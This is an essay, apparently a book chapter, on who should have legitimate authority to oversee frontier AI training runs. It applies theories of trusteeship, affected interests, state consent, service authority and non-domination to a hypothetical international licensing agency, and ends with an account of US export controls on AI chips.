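The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti would leave decisions with states but change whom they must answer to. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2013) writes that sovereignty used to resemble owning a large estate surrounded by rivers or deserts. Today it is more like owning a small flat in a crowded tower block of two hundred families, none of whom can move out. He concludes that a government is a trustee for humanity as well as for its own people.

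Benvenisti's summary in *AJIL Symposium* (2013) gives three grounds for this. People value self-determination because they want control over their own lives, and they lose it if foreign governments shape their lives without hearing them. Governments must also recognise the equal worth of all individuals, and so must justify treating foreigners differently. Finally, the earth belongs to everyone, yet each state keeps everyone else off part of it. *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2015) traces the last idea to an image that the jurist Hugo Grotius took from Cicero, in which states hold territory as spectators hold seats in a theatre, for the duration of the show.

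The duties that follow are modest. A government must consider foreigners' interests when it makes policy, give the people its policy affects a voice, and accommodate them when it loses nothing by doing so. In catastrophes it may also have to accept some loss. It can still give its own citizens priority. These duties apply whether or not other governments reciprocate, although Benvenisti accepts that a government can take a lack of reciprocity into account in deciding what to do.

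Under trusteeship, the legislature would have to hear from people abroad and explain why it accepted the risk to them before voting to continue the run in the hard case. The 2001 articles on transboundary harm, by comparison, mainly require states to notify and consult other governments. The legislature would still decide, and Benvenisti says that trusteeship does not justify intervention by other states. Trusteeship is therefore partly compatible with Kratsios's advice that each government should legislate for its own people, since Congress could keep the decision but would also have to answer to people abroad.

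One objection is that a trustee may neglect the people it is supposed to serve. Benvenisti replies that people speak of trustees precisely when they lack confidence in whoever holds the power, which is why trustees must account for their actions and submit to monitoring. This is a good argument for some outside review, but it does not show that the reviewer should be able to stop a training run. The idea of trusteeship also has some legal support. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" when discussing duties to future generations in its 2025 opinion on climate change, and Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, argues that the opinion supports his theory in several important respects. But the opinion is advisory and concerns greenhouse gases, so a government could fairly deny that it settles anything about AI.

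### Who should have a say

The duty to give foreigners a voice raises the question of which foreigners should have one. The political theorists Fung and Gray point out that many theories of democracy presume a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory. The all-affected principle instead gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Warren (2017) explains in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that this is appealing because people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control.

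Robert Goodin defended a demanding version of the all-affected principle in a 2007 article and restates it in *Democratically Binding* (2011). He objects to the usual practice of accepting whatever group history has produced, because if a community may define its own members however it likes, then Australia did nothing undemocratic when it denied Aboriginal people the vote. His principle would give a vote to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda.

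The word "possible" prevents a circular argument, as the hard case shows. Suppose only the people whom the final decision affects may vote. If the run continues, it endangers foreigners, so they should have had votes. But their votes might have stopped the run, in which case it would not have endangered them and they should not have had votes. Goodin avoids this by counting everyone whom any available outcome would affect. He accepts that this points to giving everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. He thinks including too many people does no harm, because people with no interest in a question would vote at random and cancel each other out.

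That last assumption is doubtful for frontier AI. Voters in a rival country have an interest in stopping an American training run even if it is safe, because it might give the United States an advantage. Under Goodin's principle, that interest is a reason to include them, but the vote would then be about power as much as safety.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, also ask whether a person's interests must be actually, probably or merely possibly affected. For a training run with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the answer largely determines whether foreigners get a say. If actual effects are required and the catastrophe does not happen, the run harms nobody, so foreigners get no say on that ground, however reckless the run was. Requiring probable effects also excludes them, because the chance of harm is so low. Only counting possible effects gives everyone a say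 because of the danger. A defender of the stricter versions could reply that exposure to a serious risk already affects people, much as holding a loaded gun to someone's head wrongs him even if it never fires. That seems right for serious risks, but if the principle covered every imaginable risk, the whole world would get a vote on every factory.

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, under which people should have a say in the rules that govern them. Benvenisti cites the philosopher Nancy Fraser's version, which gives a say to everyone subject to a structure of governance that sets the ground rules for their interaction. A Kenyan does not have to obey American law on training runs, so on a narrow reading she has no claim to a say in it, even if a run might kill her. Fraser's wording could support a broader reading if the few countries with frontier developers came to set the terms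 on which everyone else uses AI.

The two principles give different people a voice, as the table shows for a dangerous run.

| Decision | All affected | All subjected, read narrowly |
|---|---|---|
| A country allows the run, with no treaty in force | Nearly everyone in the world | People who live under that country's law |
| The example agency licenses or suspends the run | Nearly everyone in the world | People in all the member states |
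| Members restrict sales of chips to a non-party | People in the non-party, and everyone its systems might endanger | People in the member states, and also in the non-party if the rules claim to bind them |

The all-subjected principle is more favorable to national control before a treaty exists, but once the agency is set up, people in every member state can claim a voice in its rules. A government that uses the principle to exclude foreigners from its own decisions could not then deny people in smaller member states a say in the agency's decisions.

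Under either principle, people can have a voice without equal votes. They might have a right to a hearing, or influence in proportion to their stake. The project described earlier has a benefit of $1 trillion and a possible loss of $100 trillion, and its host country keeps 40 per cent of the benefit and bears 4 per cent of the loss. One simple measure of a country's stake adds its expected gain to its expected loss. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, the host has about 37 per cent of the total stake. At 1 per cent it has 22 per cent, and at 5 per cent only 10 per cent. On this measure, the host deserves less influence the more dangerous the project is. However, nobody could calculate the shares without first agreeing on the probability of catastrophe, which is disputed.

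### What cosmopolitans would oppose in an agency

If only individuals ultimately matter, an international body that protects them badly or ignores them has no better claim to authority than a state that does the same. Cosmopolitans can therefore oppose an agency even if it reduces the danger.

If a few rich countries ran the agency, licensed their own companies and refused everyone else's, they would violate two standards defended by Fox-Decent, a legal theorist who treats public authority as a kind of trust. The first is that no party may dictate terms to another of equal standing. The second is that an international body must act in a way that can be understood as acting on behalf of the people subject to it. There is good historical reason for suspicion. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel held that the earth belongs to mankind in general, and used this to justify European colonies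 on land he thought its inhabitants did not need. The powers that met in Berlin in 1885 claimed to care for the well-being of Africans while formalising the division of Africa among themselves. Benvenisti takes this record seriously and answers that poor people must be agents with an effective voice, rather than objects of somebody else's concern. An agency that protected Africans without consulting them would therefore be at fault even if the protection worked.

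Refusing a licence can also lead to deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suspended model would have led to a medicine that saves 100,000 people a year, mostly in poor countries. If the suspension delays the medicine by three months, 25,000 people die who would have been saved. If the catastrophe in question would kill eight billion people, the suspension still saves more lives on average than it loses, as long as it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about three in a million. A cosmopolitan who adds up lives would therefore often accept the delay, but nobody can measure probabilities that small. The agency would need evidence about the particular run, and it would have to count the people waiting for the medicine. Many of them live in countries that will never host a frontier developer, which is one reason poorer countries may ask for a share of the benefits as well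 as safety.

Cosmopolitans also have reason to share Walzer's fear of a worldwide power that would leave people no refuge. That fear counts against letting a single state gain a decisive lead in AI, and so in favour of an agency that could prevent it. It also counts against an agency that reserved legal access to the most capable systems for itself or its friends. Pogge's proposal offers some protection against both, because it gives no single level of government all the power.

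### Objections to global authority

Critics of global democracy often argue that democracy needs a people, and that humanity is not one. Voters accept defeat partly because they trust the other side and expect to share a future with it. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano adds that citizens of one state share a "common world" in which nearly all their interests are bound up together, while people in different states do not. In a worldwide vote, Americans would have about 4 per cent of the votes, and a group that small could lose repeatedly on matters that concern it much more than anyone else.

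Cosmopolitans can reply that institutions often come before the sense of being one people. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, points out that the Reform Acts, which widened the British electorate, came very late in democratisation. Limits on the king's arbitrary power had come centuries before most people could vote. If global institutions develop in the same order, the first step is to make powerful actors answerable to somebody, and a world parliament may come much later or never. Goodin admits that global democracy might be undesirable in the world as it is, because people's empathy is limited.

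Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, objects that before asking who should vote on common rules, one must show that people have a duty to live under them at all. Immanuel Kant argued that people who cannot avoid dealing with each other must submit to a common legal order. Lefkowitz argues that if people can treat each other justly by limiting their dealings, they may choose whether to join such an order. He thinks that countries today are not interdependent enough for justice to require common laws that substantially erode sovereignty. In his view, the rules they must accept are mostly those that keep them independent of each other, such as the ban on aggressive war and the rules on responsibility for cross-border pollution.

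This is a good argument against world government and against international rules for most uses of AI. A country that dislikes another's chatbots can keep them out, but it can't escape a global catastrophe by limiting its dealings with other countries. If a training run might cause one, people abroad are in the position Kant described, even if they buy nothing from the developer's country. Even if the host government promised to permit only runs that are safe for everyone, the two sides would still disagree about what is safe enough, and foreigners who can't avoid the danger have a strong claim to a common judge. The strength of that claim depends on the evidence of danger, and a break-in at a statistics portal doesn't establish that kind of interdependence.

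Lefkowitz allows for exceptions. He disagrees with the political theorist Laura Valentini, who thinks Bangladeshis have a greater stake than the British in decisions about climate change. In his view, the two peoples may want different limits on warming, but in the long run they have an equal interest in the outcome. He calls climate policy one of perhaps very few matters in which everyone on earth has a significant and roughly equal stake. The risk of a global AI disaster could be another. If so, the host country's larger share of the benefit would not entitle it to extra votes, contrary to the calculation above.

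Kant gave the classic warning about global power in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that laws lose their force as the range of government grows, and that a "soulless despotism" would destroy the seeds of good and finally collapse into anarchy. Scholars disagree about what he feared. According to *Kant on the despotic danger of a world state*, Pauline Kleingeld thinks he objected only to a world state created by violence, and Arthur Ripstein thinks he was rejecting colonialism. The article disputes both readings, partly because Kant accepted that civil society usually began with violence, so a violent origin would not by itself make a world state despotic.

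If Kant was worried about size and distance, his warning still applies to a peaceful world state. Koenig-Archibugi is more hopeful, and argues in *The controversial case for a world government* that such a government need not bring tyranny. But cosmopolitans do not have to show this, because even liberal cosmopolitans do not claim that concern for all individuals requires a world government, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*. Pogge (1997), in *Europa y una federación global*, thinks that Kant saw only two options, a federation too weak to secure peace and a dangerous world state, because he wrongly believed that sovereignty cannot be divided. Without that belief, Kant might have endorsed an arrangement between the two, which the European Union partly is.

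### Whether one narrow task avoids these objections

An agency that only licenses very large training runs largely avoids the objection about a global people. Its members have to agree that a global disaster would be terrible and on how much risk of one to accept, but not on how to live, what to teach children or how to tax the rich. Agreeing that a disaster would be terrible is easy, but agreeing on the acceptable risk is hard, and the side that lost that dispute would still have to accept the decision without much trust in the others.

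Kant's point about distance is also much weaker here, because the agency would act through national governments. It would have no army or taxes of its own, so it could hardly tyrannise ordinary people, whose states could still protect them.

But a body with only one task can become very powerful if much else comes to depend on that task. If frontier AI becomes as important to medicine, industry and war as its developers expect, whoever decides who may build it will influence all three. The agency's power would grow without any change to the treaty or the threshold. A cosmopolitan who accepts the agency today because it is narrow should want its members to reconsider it regularly.

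A narrow task can also distort the agency's judgment. If its officials are blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a cure, they will tend to refuse too many licences, just as a national regulator tends to allow too much. The treaty could correct this by requiring them to consider the benefits of each training run and who would receive them. But they would then be deciding on health and economic development as well as safety, and the agency's claim to have a single task would be much weaker. Subsidiarity suggests a compromise in which the agency judges the danger, and its members' legislatures decide in advance, in the treaty, how much danger each kind of benefit can justify.

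## Consent and other tests of legitimate international authority

An agency could keep to that compromise and still give an order that a national legislature considers a mistake. In the hard case, the majority believes that the company has fixed the half-trained model, and the agency's good purpose gives the majority no reason to change its mind. The agency would need a right to rule, which would give the country reason to comply even with a decision it thought wrong. Philosophers disagree about what gives an international body this right, and the example agency does better on some of their tests than on others.

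### Legitimate but not fully just

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Buchanan and Keohane divide the right to rule into two parts. An institution's officials must be morally justified in making rules and penalizing violations. The people subject to the rules must also have "content-independent" reasons to comply, or at least not to obstruct others who do. Someone who joins a club and agrees to follow its rules has such a reason, because her agreement covers even the rules she finds pointless.

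Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just. People disagree about what justice demands, so if each government supported an agency only when it met that government's own standard of justice, no agency would have enough support to work. Even if everyone agreed, progress towards justice needs effective institutions, and refusing to support imperfect ones would delay it. A Kenyan diplomat might reasonably think African countries have too few seats on the agency's board. If the agency is legitimate, she should campaign for more seats, but having too few does not entitle her government to ignore a suspension order in the meantime. If the injustice were very serious, however, the agency would lose its right to rule.

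### State consent in its plain form

By the simplest test, an international institution is legitimate if and only if states created it by consent, through the procedures of international law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*, the International Court of Justice in 1996 described consent, together with sovereignty, as "the very basis of international law". The test appeals to governments because they can read a treaty before deciding whether to accept it.

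The example agency easily passes the plain consent test in every state that ratified its treaty, and it has no authority anywhere else. Of the four things a state might mean by refusing, staying out is therefore legitimate under this test, and defiance by a member is not.

However, states already live under some rules they never accepted. A newly independent country must follow customary international law that formed before it existed, and most lawyers think that no state can withdraw from the UN Charter on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia also asks why consent should matter so much when international law could prevent wars or slow climate change if all states complied. A supporter of consent can answer that rules states never accepted lack legitimacy, but keeping the theory simple is a weak reason to draw that conclusion.

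Buchanan and Keohane's main objection to consent as a test of legitimacy is that governments which systematically violate their people's human rights are themselves illegitimate, so they have no legitimacy to pass on to an institution. Their consent can still be useful, because an agency that inspects rival data centres needs every government that hosts them to grant access, whether or not that government has a right to rule.

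Counting only the consent of democracies avoids this problem, but Buchanan and Keohane think even that is not enough. A weak democracy has little choice about joining a body like the WTO. Many of the people an institution affects live under undemocratic governments, and democratic governments answer to their own voters, not to them. Officials also make many decisions that no voter foresaw.

This last problem is serious in the hard case. A voter is connected to the suspension only through an elected legislature, a treaty it ratified perhaps ten years earlier, and a board that interprets the treaty. Buchanan and Keohane say that after so many steps, the popular will can have only nominal influence. A compute cap would largely avoid this problem.

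How a country consents may matter as much as whether it does. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, think that when accepting international law would significantly change a democracy's constitution or reduce its political self-determination, there is a strong presumption that the public should debate the change and choose it. An agency that licensed a handful of training runs would probably not have effects that large at first, but it might later if much of the economy came to depend on the systems it licensed.

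### What consent costs and whom it protects

At talks in November 2026, about 100 countries backed regulation of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Decisions required consensus, and the meeting ended with only a promise of further talks.

Arithmetic suggests why consensus so often produces this result. If each of 190 states independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, the chance that none objected would be about 15 per cent. Real governments influence one another, and some are much more likely to object than others, but under a consensus rule the government that least wants an agreement still has the most power over it.

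A consent requirement, unlike a consensus rule, only prevents a treaty from binding states that have not joined, so the 100 countries could still write a treaty of their own. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997, after consensus-based talks had failed to produce one. The United States, Russia and China have never joined, but the ban still helps the countries that have, because clearing mines makes a country's own fields safer whatever other countries do.

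Frontier AI is much less suited to this approach. A treaty among 100 countries with no frontier developers would give the agency almost nothing to license and would leave their people as exposed as before to a dangerous training run elsewhere. A consent requirement therefore leaves the danger in place unless the few governments that host the developers agree.

Karlsson Schaffer's conference draft *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* (2010) argues that Buchanan and Keohane dismiss state consent too quickly. Defenders of consent have traditionally valued it as a buffer against power politics. If nobody may impose rules on a small state without its agreement, great powers find it harder to bully that state, and its democracy and its people's rights may be safer as a result. A cosmopolitan who cares only about individuals could accept this defence, because it does not depend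 on treating states as if they were persons.

Buchanan and Keohane had considered a similar argument and replied that requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto over legitimacy. They also thought weak states, which are the majority in most international bodies, have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than inside them. Karlsson Schaffer finds this highly contentious and points out that some institutions give weak states unequal representation or none at all.

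Both sides are partly right about the example agency. A consent requirement protects a poor country from new duties, because the country can stay out of a treaty that would stop it from ever training frontier systems. But it gives the country little influence over the treaty's terms. The requirement gives far more power to the United States and China, which create most of the danger and whose consent the agency needs far more.

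### Christiano's fair association

Thomas Christiano tries to keep what is valuable in consent without giving every state an unlimited right to refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he criticises global democracy and prefers a fair association of democratic states. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, Christiano (2016) gives several reasons for building on states. They are by far the most effective means yet found of making power accountable to people. Their systems of rights and welfare took centuries to develop and are easily damaged. Democratic states can also represent their members abroad, which gives the people who will live under a treaty some say in its contents.

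Christiano also thinks that states share some morally mandatory aims that they can achieve only by cooperating. These include peace and security, protection from the worst human rights violations, avoiding global environmental disaster, relieving severe poverty, and a decent system of trade. Nearly all states have committed to these aims but disagree about how to pursue them, so it is useful to let them try different methods. A state may refuse a particular agreement if it does so in good faith, on grounds that reasonable people could share, and proposes a feasible alternative.

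A state loses this protection if its refusal is irrational, unscrupulous or self-defeating. Christiano's example of irrationality is a government that rejects a climate agreement because it denies what 97 per cent of well-informed scientists accept. A state is unscrupulous if it wants to benefit from other countries' efforts without contributing. A refusal is self-defeating if it would wreck the shared aim, as when some drivers adopt their own rules of the road because they think them better. Other states may then pressure the refusing state, or perhaps even coerce it, provided this is proportionate and prudent.

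Agreements must also be fair, as well as free of force and deception. Ideally, states would bargain with equal power, or with power in proportion to their populations and what they have at stake. Christiano admits that this is impossible while wealth is so unequal. He suggests holding transparent conferences, because rich countries don't like to be seen exploiting poor ones, and forming coalitions of poor countries, which could work somewhat like trade unions.

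Under this test, the example agency would have legitimate authority over its members if they negotiated the treaty fairly. A treaty that the United States and China drafted together and offered to other countries as a finished text would do badly on it, even if 150 countries ratified the treaty.

The test is harder to apply to the American refusal, because Christiano's list of aims does not include avoiding an AI catastrophe. That aim arguably follows from the others, since a disaster that killed millions would defeat most of them. But Christiano relies on aims that nearly all states agree require cooperation, and the United States denies that AI safety requires common governance.

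Suppose avoiding such a disaster does count. Experts disagree about the danger far more than climate scientists disagree about warming, so a government that doubts the need for an agency is not irrational. It would still have to offer a feasible alternative. Domestic testing and the narrow deal on AI incidents between the United States and China are at least the beginning of one, but they give other countries no way to check what happens inside American data centres. If the United States is really refusing because it expects to win a race for superintelligence, its refusal looks much more like an unscrupulous one. President Trump has given that reason in public, while Kratsios mostly appeals to self-government.

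The test's main weakness is that somebody has to decide which refusals are reasonable. Christiano leaves this to the community of states, which would include America's rivals and many governments that would like access to American technology. He acknowledges that powerful states could use these judgments for "neo-imperial imposition", but makes no firm recommendation about which institutions should prevent it. Without an impartial judge, a government that refuses in good faith has little protection from another government that wants to call it unscrupulous.

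### Buchanan and Keohane's complex standard

Buchanan and Keohane also reject global democracy as a requirement, because no worldwide political structure or public exists to support it. They instead propose a standard that combines the consent of democracies with tests of what an institution does and how openly it works.

They hold a strong presumption that an institution is illegitimate without the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. Members might give ongoing consent by periodically reaffirming the treaty. Not every democracy has to agree. An institution that restrains unjust wars would not become illegitimate just because a democracy waging one opposed it. By analogy, the agency would not lose its legitimacy just because the one democracy conducting dangerous training runs objected. The analogy holds only to the extent that other countries can show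 the runs are dangerous.

An institution should satisfy three further criteria. "Minimal moral acceptability" means that it must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. The example agency would very probably pass this test. It could fail if it repeatedly delayed systems that would prevent famine, although Buchanan and Keohane warn against assuming that an institution has a duty to provide something just because it could.

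"Comparative benefit" means that the institution provides something people could not otherwise get, and that no feasible, morally acceptable alternative would do much better without excessive burdens in switching to it. By this criterion, the agency's power to suspend would be hard to justify if inspection and shared test results alone could stop national regulators from accepting too much risk to foreigners.

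"Institutional integrity" requires an institution to follow its own procedures and pursue the goals it announces. Buchanan and Keohane's example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the responsible UN bodies did not follow the prescribed accountability procedures. Buchanan and Keohane also cite Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. A licensing agency could easily do the same by holding a Brazilian developer to strict conditions while quietly exempting an American or Chinese one.

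An institution can have a good claim to legitimacy without fully meeting all three criteria. Buchanan and Keohane call them "counting principles", meaning that the more of them an institution satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim. They would accept a body that lacked integrity if it protected basic rights and every alternative was worse.

Outsiders will often find it hard to check whether an institution meets these criteria, so Buchanan and Keohane also require openness. Outsiders must be able to challenge the institution's goals and whom it answers to, because accountability alone is not enough. The World Bank has long answered to its biggest donors, which may have made its faults worse. An institution must also publicly justify its most important decisions. If it refuses to release the information that critics need, they may presume that it is illegitimate.

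The agency would find this the most difficult part of the standard to meet. Its files would describe unreleased models, security measures and perhaps ways around a model's safeguards, and publishing them all would help thieves and criminals. Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can do harm, but they want a very strong presumption in its favour. In the hard case, the board could publish what kind of test the model failed, why the company's fix did not satisfy the board and what would end the suspension, while keeping the technical details secret. If it announced only the suspension, critics would have good reason to doubt everything else about the board.

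Karlsson Schaffer doubts that openness can do as much as Buchanan and Keohane hope. They treat disputes about rights and goals partly as uncertainty, which better information might reduce, whereas he thinks people simply disagree. He also asks who must benefit for an institution to pass the test of comparative benefit. A delay that makes Kenyans safer might deprive American patients of a medicine, and published data cannot determine how to weigh one against the other. The consent of democracies raises a similar problem, because Buchanan and Keohane do not settle whether Iceland should count as much as India, which has more than 3,500 times as many people.

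Christiano raises a different objection, that an institution that usually does good gives people a reason to follow its good orders but not, as far as he can see, its bad ones. The majority in the hard case could likewise admit that the agency makes the world safer and still ask why they should obey an order they think is a mistake.

### Authority as a service

According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception", an authority is justified by helping the people subject to it do what they already have reason to do. The central condition, usually called the normal justification thesis, is that *A* has legitimate authority over *B* if *B* would comply better with the reasons that apply to *B* by intending to follow *A*'s directives than by not doing so. This formulation comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia, which draws on Raz and on John Tasioulas, who applied the theory to international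 law.

A hypothetical example shows why this could justify obeying an order that seems wrong. Suppose the agency and national regulators disagree about 100 training runs, and the agency is right about 70 of them. A state that always defers to the agency makes 30 mistakes, while one that always follows its own regulator makes 70. A legislature could instead defy the agency only when the agency's reasons seem weak. If it does so 30 times, but the agency was wrong in only 10 of those cases, the legislature makes 20 mistakes by defying correct orders and 20 by obeying incorrect ones, for a total of 40. To make fewer mistakes than it would by always deferring, the legislature must be right in more than half of the cases in which it defies the agency.

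The argument fails if the agency does not judge better. It would have some advantages, because it could compare test results from every developer and would owe no loyalty to the country that gained most from a training run. But international officials are not always impartial. A study by Dyevre, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, found that the sides judges of the International Court of Justice take closely match their home countries' votes in the General Assembly. Superior knowledge is also not enough by itself. Tasioulas argues that it may give people reason to believe an expert without giving them a duty to obey.

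Raz adds an independence condition, which requires that deciding the matter well be more important than deciding it for oneself. Officials might choose better spouses for people than people choose for themselves, but the choice still belongs to the couple. The matters a people should likewise decide for itself might include its constitution, its official language and what its schools teach. How much risk a country accepts for itself may also be one of them, but whether to allow a training run that could cause a disaster abroad is much harder to include.

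Raz's theory therefore gives the agency authority over only some matters. Tasioulas stresses that international law need not be legitimate as a whole, and that the same rule may have authority over one state but not another. The agency's findings on danger might bind a state with a weak regulator, but its views on which uses of AI are worthwhile would bind no state.

This flexibility causes trouble when each state applies the test to itself. The United States and China could each say that its own experts understand frontier models better than any international inspector, so the agency has no authority over it. A partial answer is that the agency could assure each state that the other was restraining its developers too, which the state's own experts could not do. But if one state ignored the agency, the other would have much less reason to follow the agency's orders. The agency's right to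 rule would therefore depend partly on its success in getting others to obey.

It is also unclear whose reasons count. Raz's test depends on the reasons of those subject to the authority, so Scherz asks in *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!* what a state's reasons are. If they are only its own people's interests, an agency that protects foreigners may not serve the state. But if they include a duty not to endanger foreigners, which both statists and cosmopolitans can accept, the agency helps the state do its duty even when an order disadvantages its citizens.

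Christiano thinks an authority with no right to rule can satisfy the test. He adapts a case from Bernard Williams about George, a chemist who opposes the Nazis but agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because a more committed and more capable Nazi would otherwise do it. George can slow production only if he keeps the job, and he can keep it only by treating Nazi orders as authoritative. Treating them this way helps him act on his own good reasons, but it doesn't give the Nazis legitimate authority over him. Similarly, a small country might do best by obeying a corrupt agency that could cut off its supply of chips, but this would not be evidence that the agency had a right to be obeyed. Defenders of Raz therefore need to add a condition on how an authority gets and uses its power.

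### Domination by an agency and without one

The philosopher Philip Pettit focuses on that power. In the republican tradition he defends, freedom means the absence of domination, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), Pettit extends this idea to peoples. He wants a world where states do not dominate their own members, and where no people is dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation.

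The abstract of Pettit's earlier chapter *Legitimate International Institutions* explains that international agencies can dominate the states they regulate, just as states can dominate individuals. Democratic control helps make a state legitimate towards its citizens, so states need some comparable control over an agency. A record of good decisions would not be enough. If the example agency had approved 50 applications in a row but could refuse the next for any reason, the applicant's country would still depend on the agency's goodwill.

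Whether the agency dominates its members therefore depends on details that the example treaty leaves open. It probably would if its board could define "serious danger" as it pleased, gave no reasons and heard no appeals. Domination would be much less likely if the treaty listed the grounds for suspension, an independent panel could overturn suspensions, and all members shared control of the board. Giving the United States and China a veto would protect only those two countries from domination.

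A defender of national sovereignty can use this test against a badly designed agency, but it also counts against having no agency. Without one, Kenyans have no control over the foreign companies and governments that decide what risks they face, or over a country that gains a decisive lead in AI. Pettit applies the test to corporations too, so a people whose legislature can't find out what its own AI developers are doing may already be under those developers' power.

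It is hard to say how much control is enough. Giving every member an equal vote would still let a majority of small states impose its will on a minority. Giving larger states more votes would reduce that danger for them but increase it for small states. Control by governments doesn't guarantee control by peoples either, since a dictator with a seat on the board could use it against his own subjects. Pettit's ideal helps identify uncontrolled power, but it is less useful for choosing between designs that each leave somebody with less control than others.

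### Who should control AI, and how

Political theorists have begun to apply these ideas to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), by Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, argues that the legitimacy of AI governance depends on procedure as well as good outcomes, and requires at least a democratic minimum. It also argues that much of today's global AI governance lacks features it would need to be legitimate.

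They also help to separate three questions that arguments about oversight often treat as one: what should be controlled, who should control it, and how. People who agree that somebody should control large training runs may still disagree about whether an international board should do it. People who accept the board may want it to review a national regulator's reasons rather than decide for itself. For the example agency, only the first question has a fairly precise answer, the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and that threshold may need to change.

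The agency could meet a democratic minimum if legislatures decided how much danger was acceptable, could revise that threshold, and received the board's reasons for its decisions. Voters would not have to choose every inspector, just as they do not choose their domestic regulators. The agency would meet this standard least well for people outside the member states and those in undemocratic ones, who would have no comparable way to influence it.

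The tests give the following results for the example agency.

| Test | Result for the example agency | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain state consent | Authority over states that ratified, none over non-parties | Gives full weight to the signatures of tyrants and of states with no real choice |
| Fair association of states | Authority over members if negotiations were fair; others may press states that refuse unreasonably | No impartial judge of which refusals are unreasonable |
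| Complex standard | Could pass with continuing democratic support and published reasons; secrecy is the main threat | Unclear whose benefits count, and why anyone should obey a mistaken order |
| Service conception | Authority over findings of danger if it judges better than states do; none over how a people uses AI | Unclear what a state's reasons are, and each state may claim to be an exception |
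| Non-domination | Fails if the board has open-ended discretion; could pass with fixed grounds, appeals and shared control | Hard to say how much control is enough among unequal states |
| Democratic minimum | Could pass if legislatures set its limits and can revise them | Leaves open how to include people without democratic representation |

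## Compute controls and the unequal treatment of states

Compute controls are rules on who may buy, own or use large quantities of advanced AI chips, and for what. The United States already uses them to limit how much computing power many foreign companies may use for AI. It relies on its own law and its hold over advanced chips, so other countries had no treaty to ratify or refuse. This reverses the usual positions in the dispute over oversight, because here Washington decides and other governments complain about decisions made abroad.

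### Why governments control chips

Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy the file, but very few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the AI chips on the market. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. The 29,000 chips that would reach the example agency's threshold in 100 days would draw roughly 40 megawatts including cooling, about as much as 30,000 American homes. A smuggler can carry a few chips in a suitcase, but a frontier developer needs tens of thousands and a very large electricity supply. In January 2025 Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that most of the large AI systems were in the United States.

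All this would help an international agency count chips and check their use. It also gives the few governments along the supply chain power over other countries that those countries cannot match. That power may not last, because China is building its own chip industry and, as Stauffacher warns, capable models increasingly run on devices outside the big data centres.

### The American controls

Exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to supply them anywhere in the world to companies based in China and certain other states, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese company could apparently still rent the same chips in somebody else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as data centres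 there met the demand.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, moved to close this route with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other states under a US arms embargo. The bureau decides each application individually. It exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

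The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's maximum speed. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for the example agency, those chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The American control therefore applies at a much smaller scale than the agency's licence would, although it limits a customer's computing capacity rather than the size of a single training run.

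A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the transactions are reported. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, except in deals between preapproved companies.

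The rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to restricted customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A data centre must also tell its supplier who owns its customers. If it refuses, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes that the bureau appears to claim authority over a service that foreigners provide outside the United States. The bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and had urged Congress to extend its powers.

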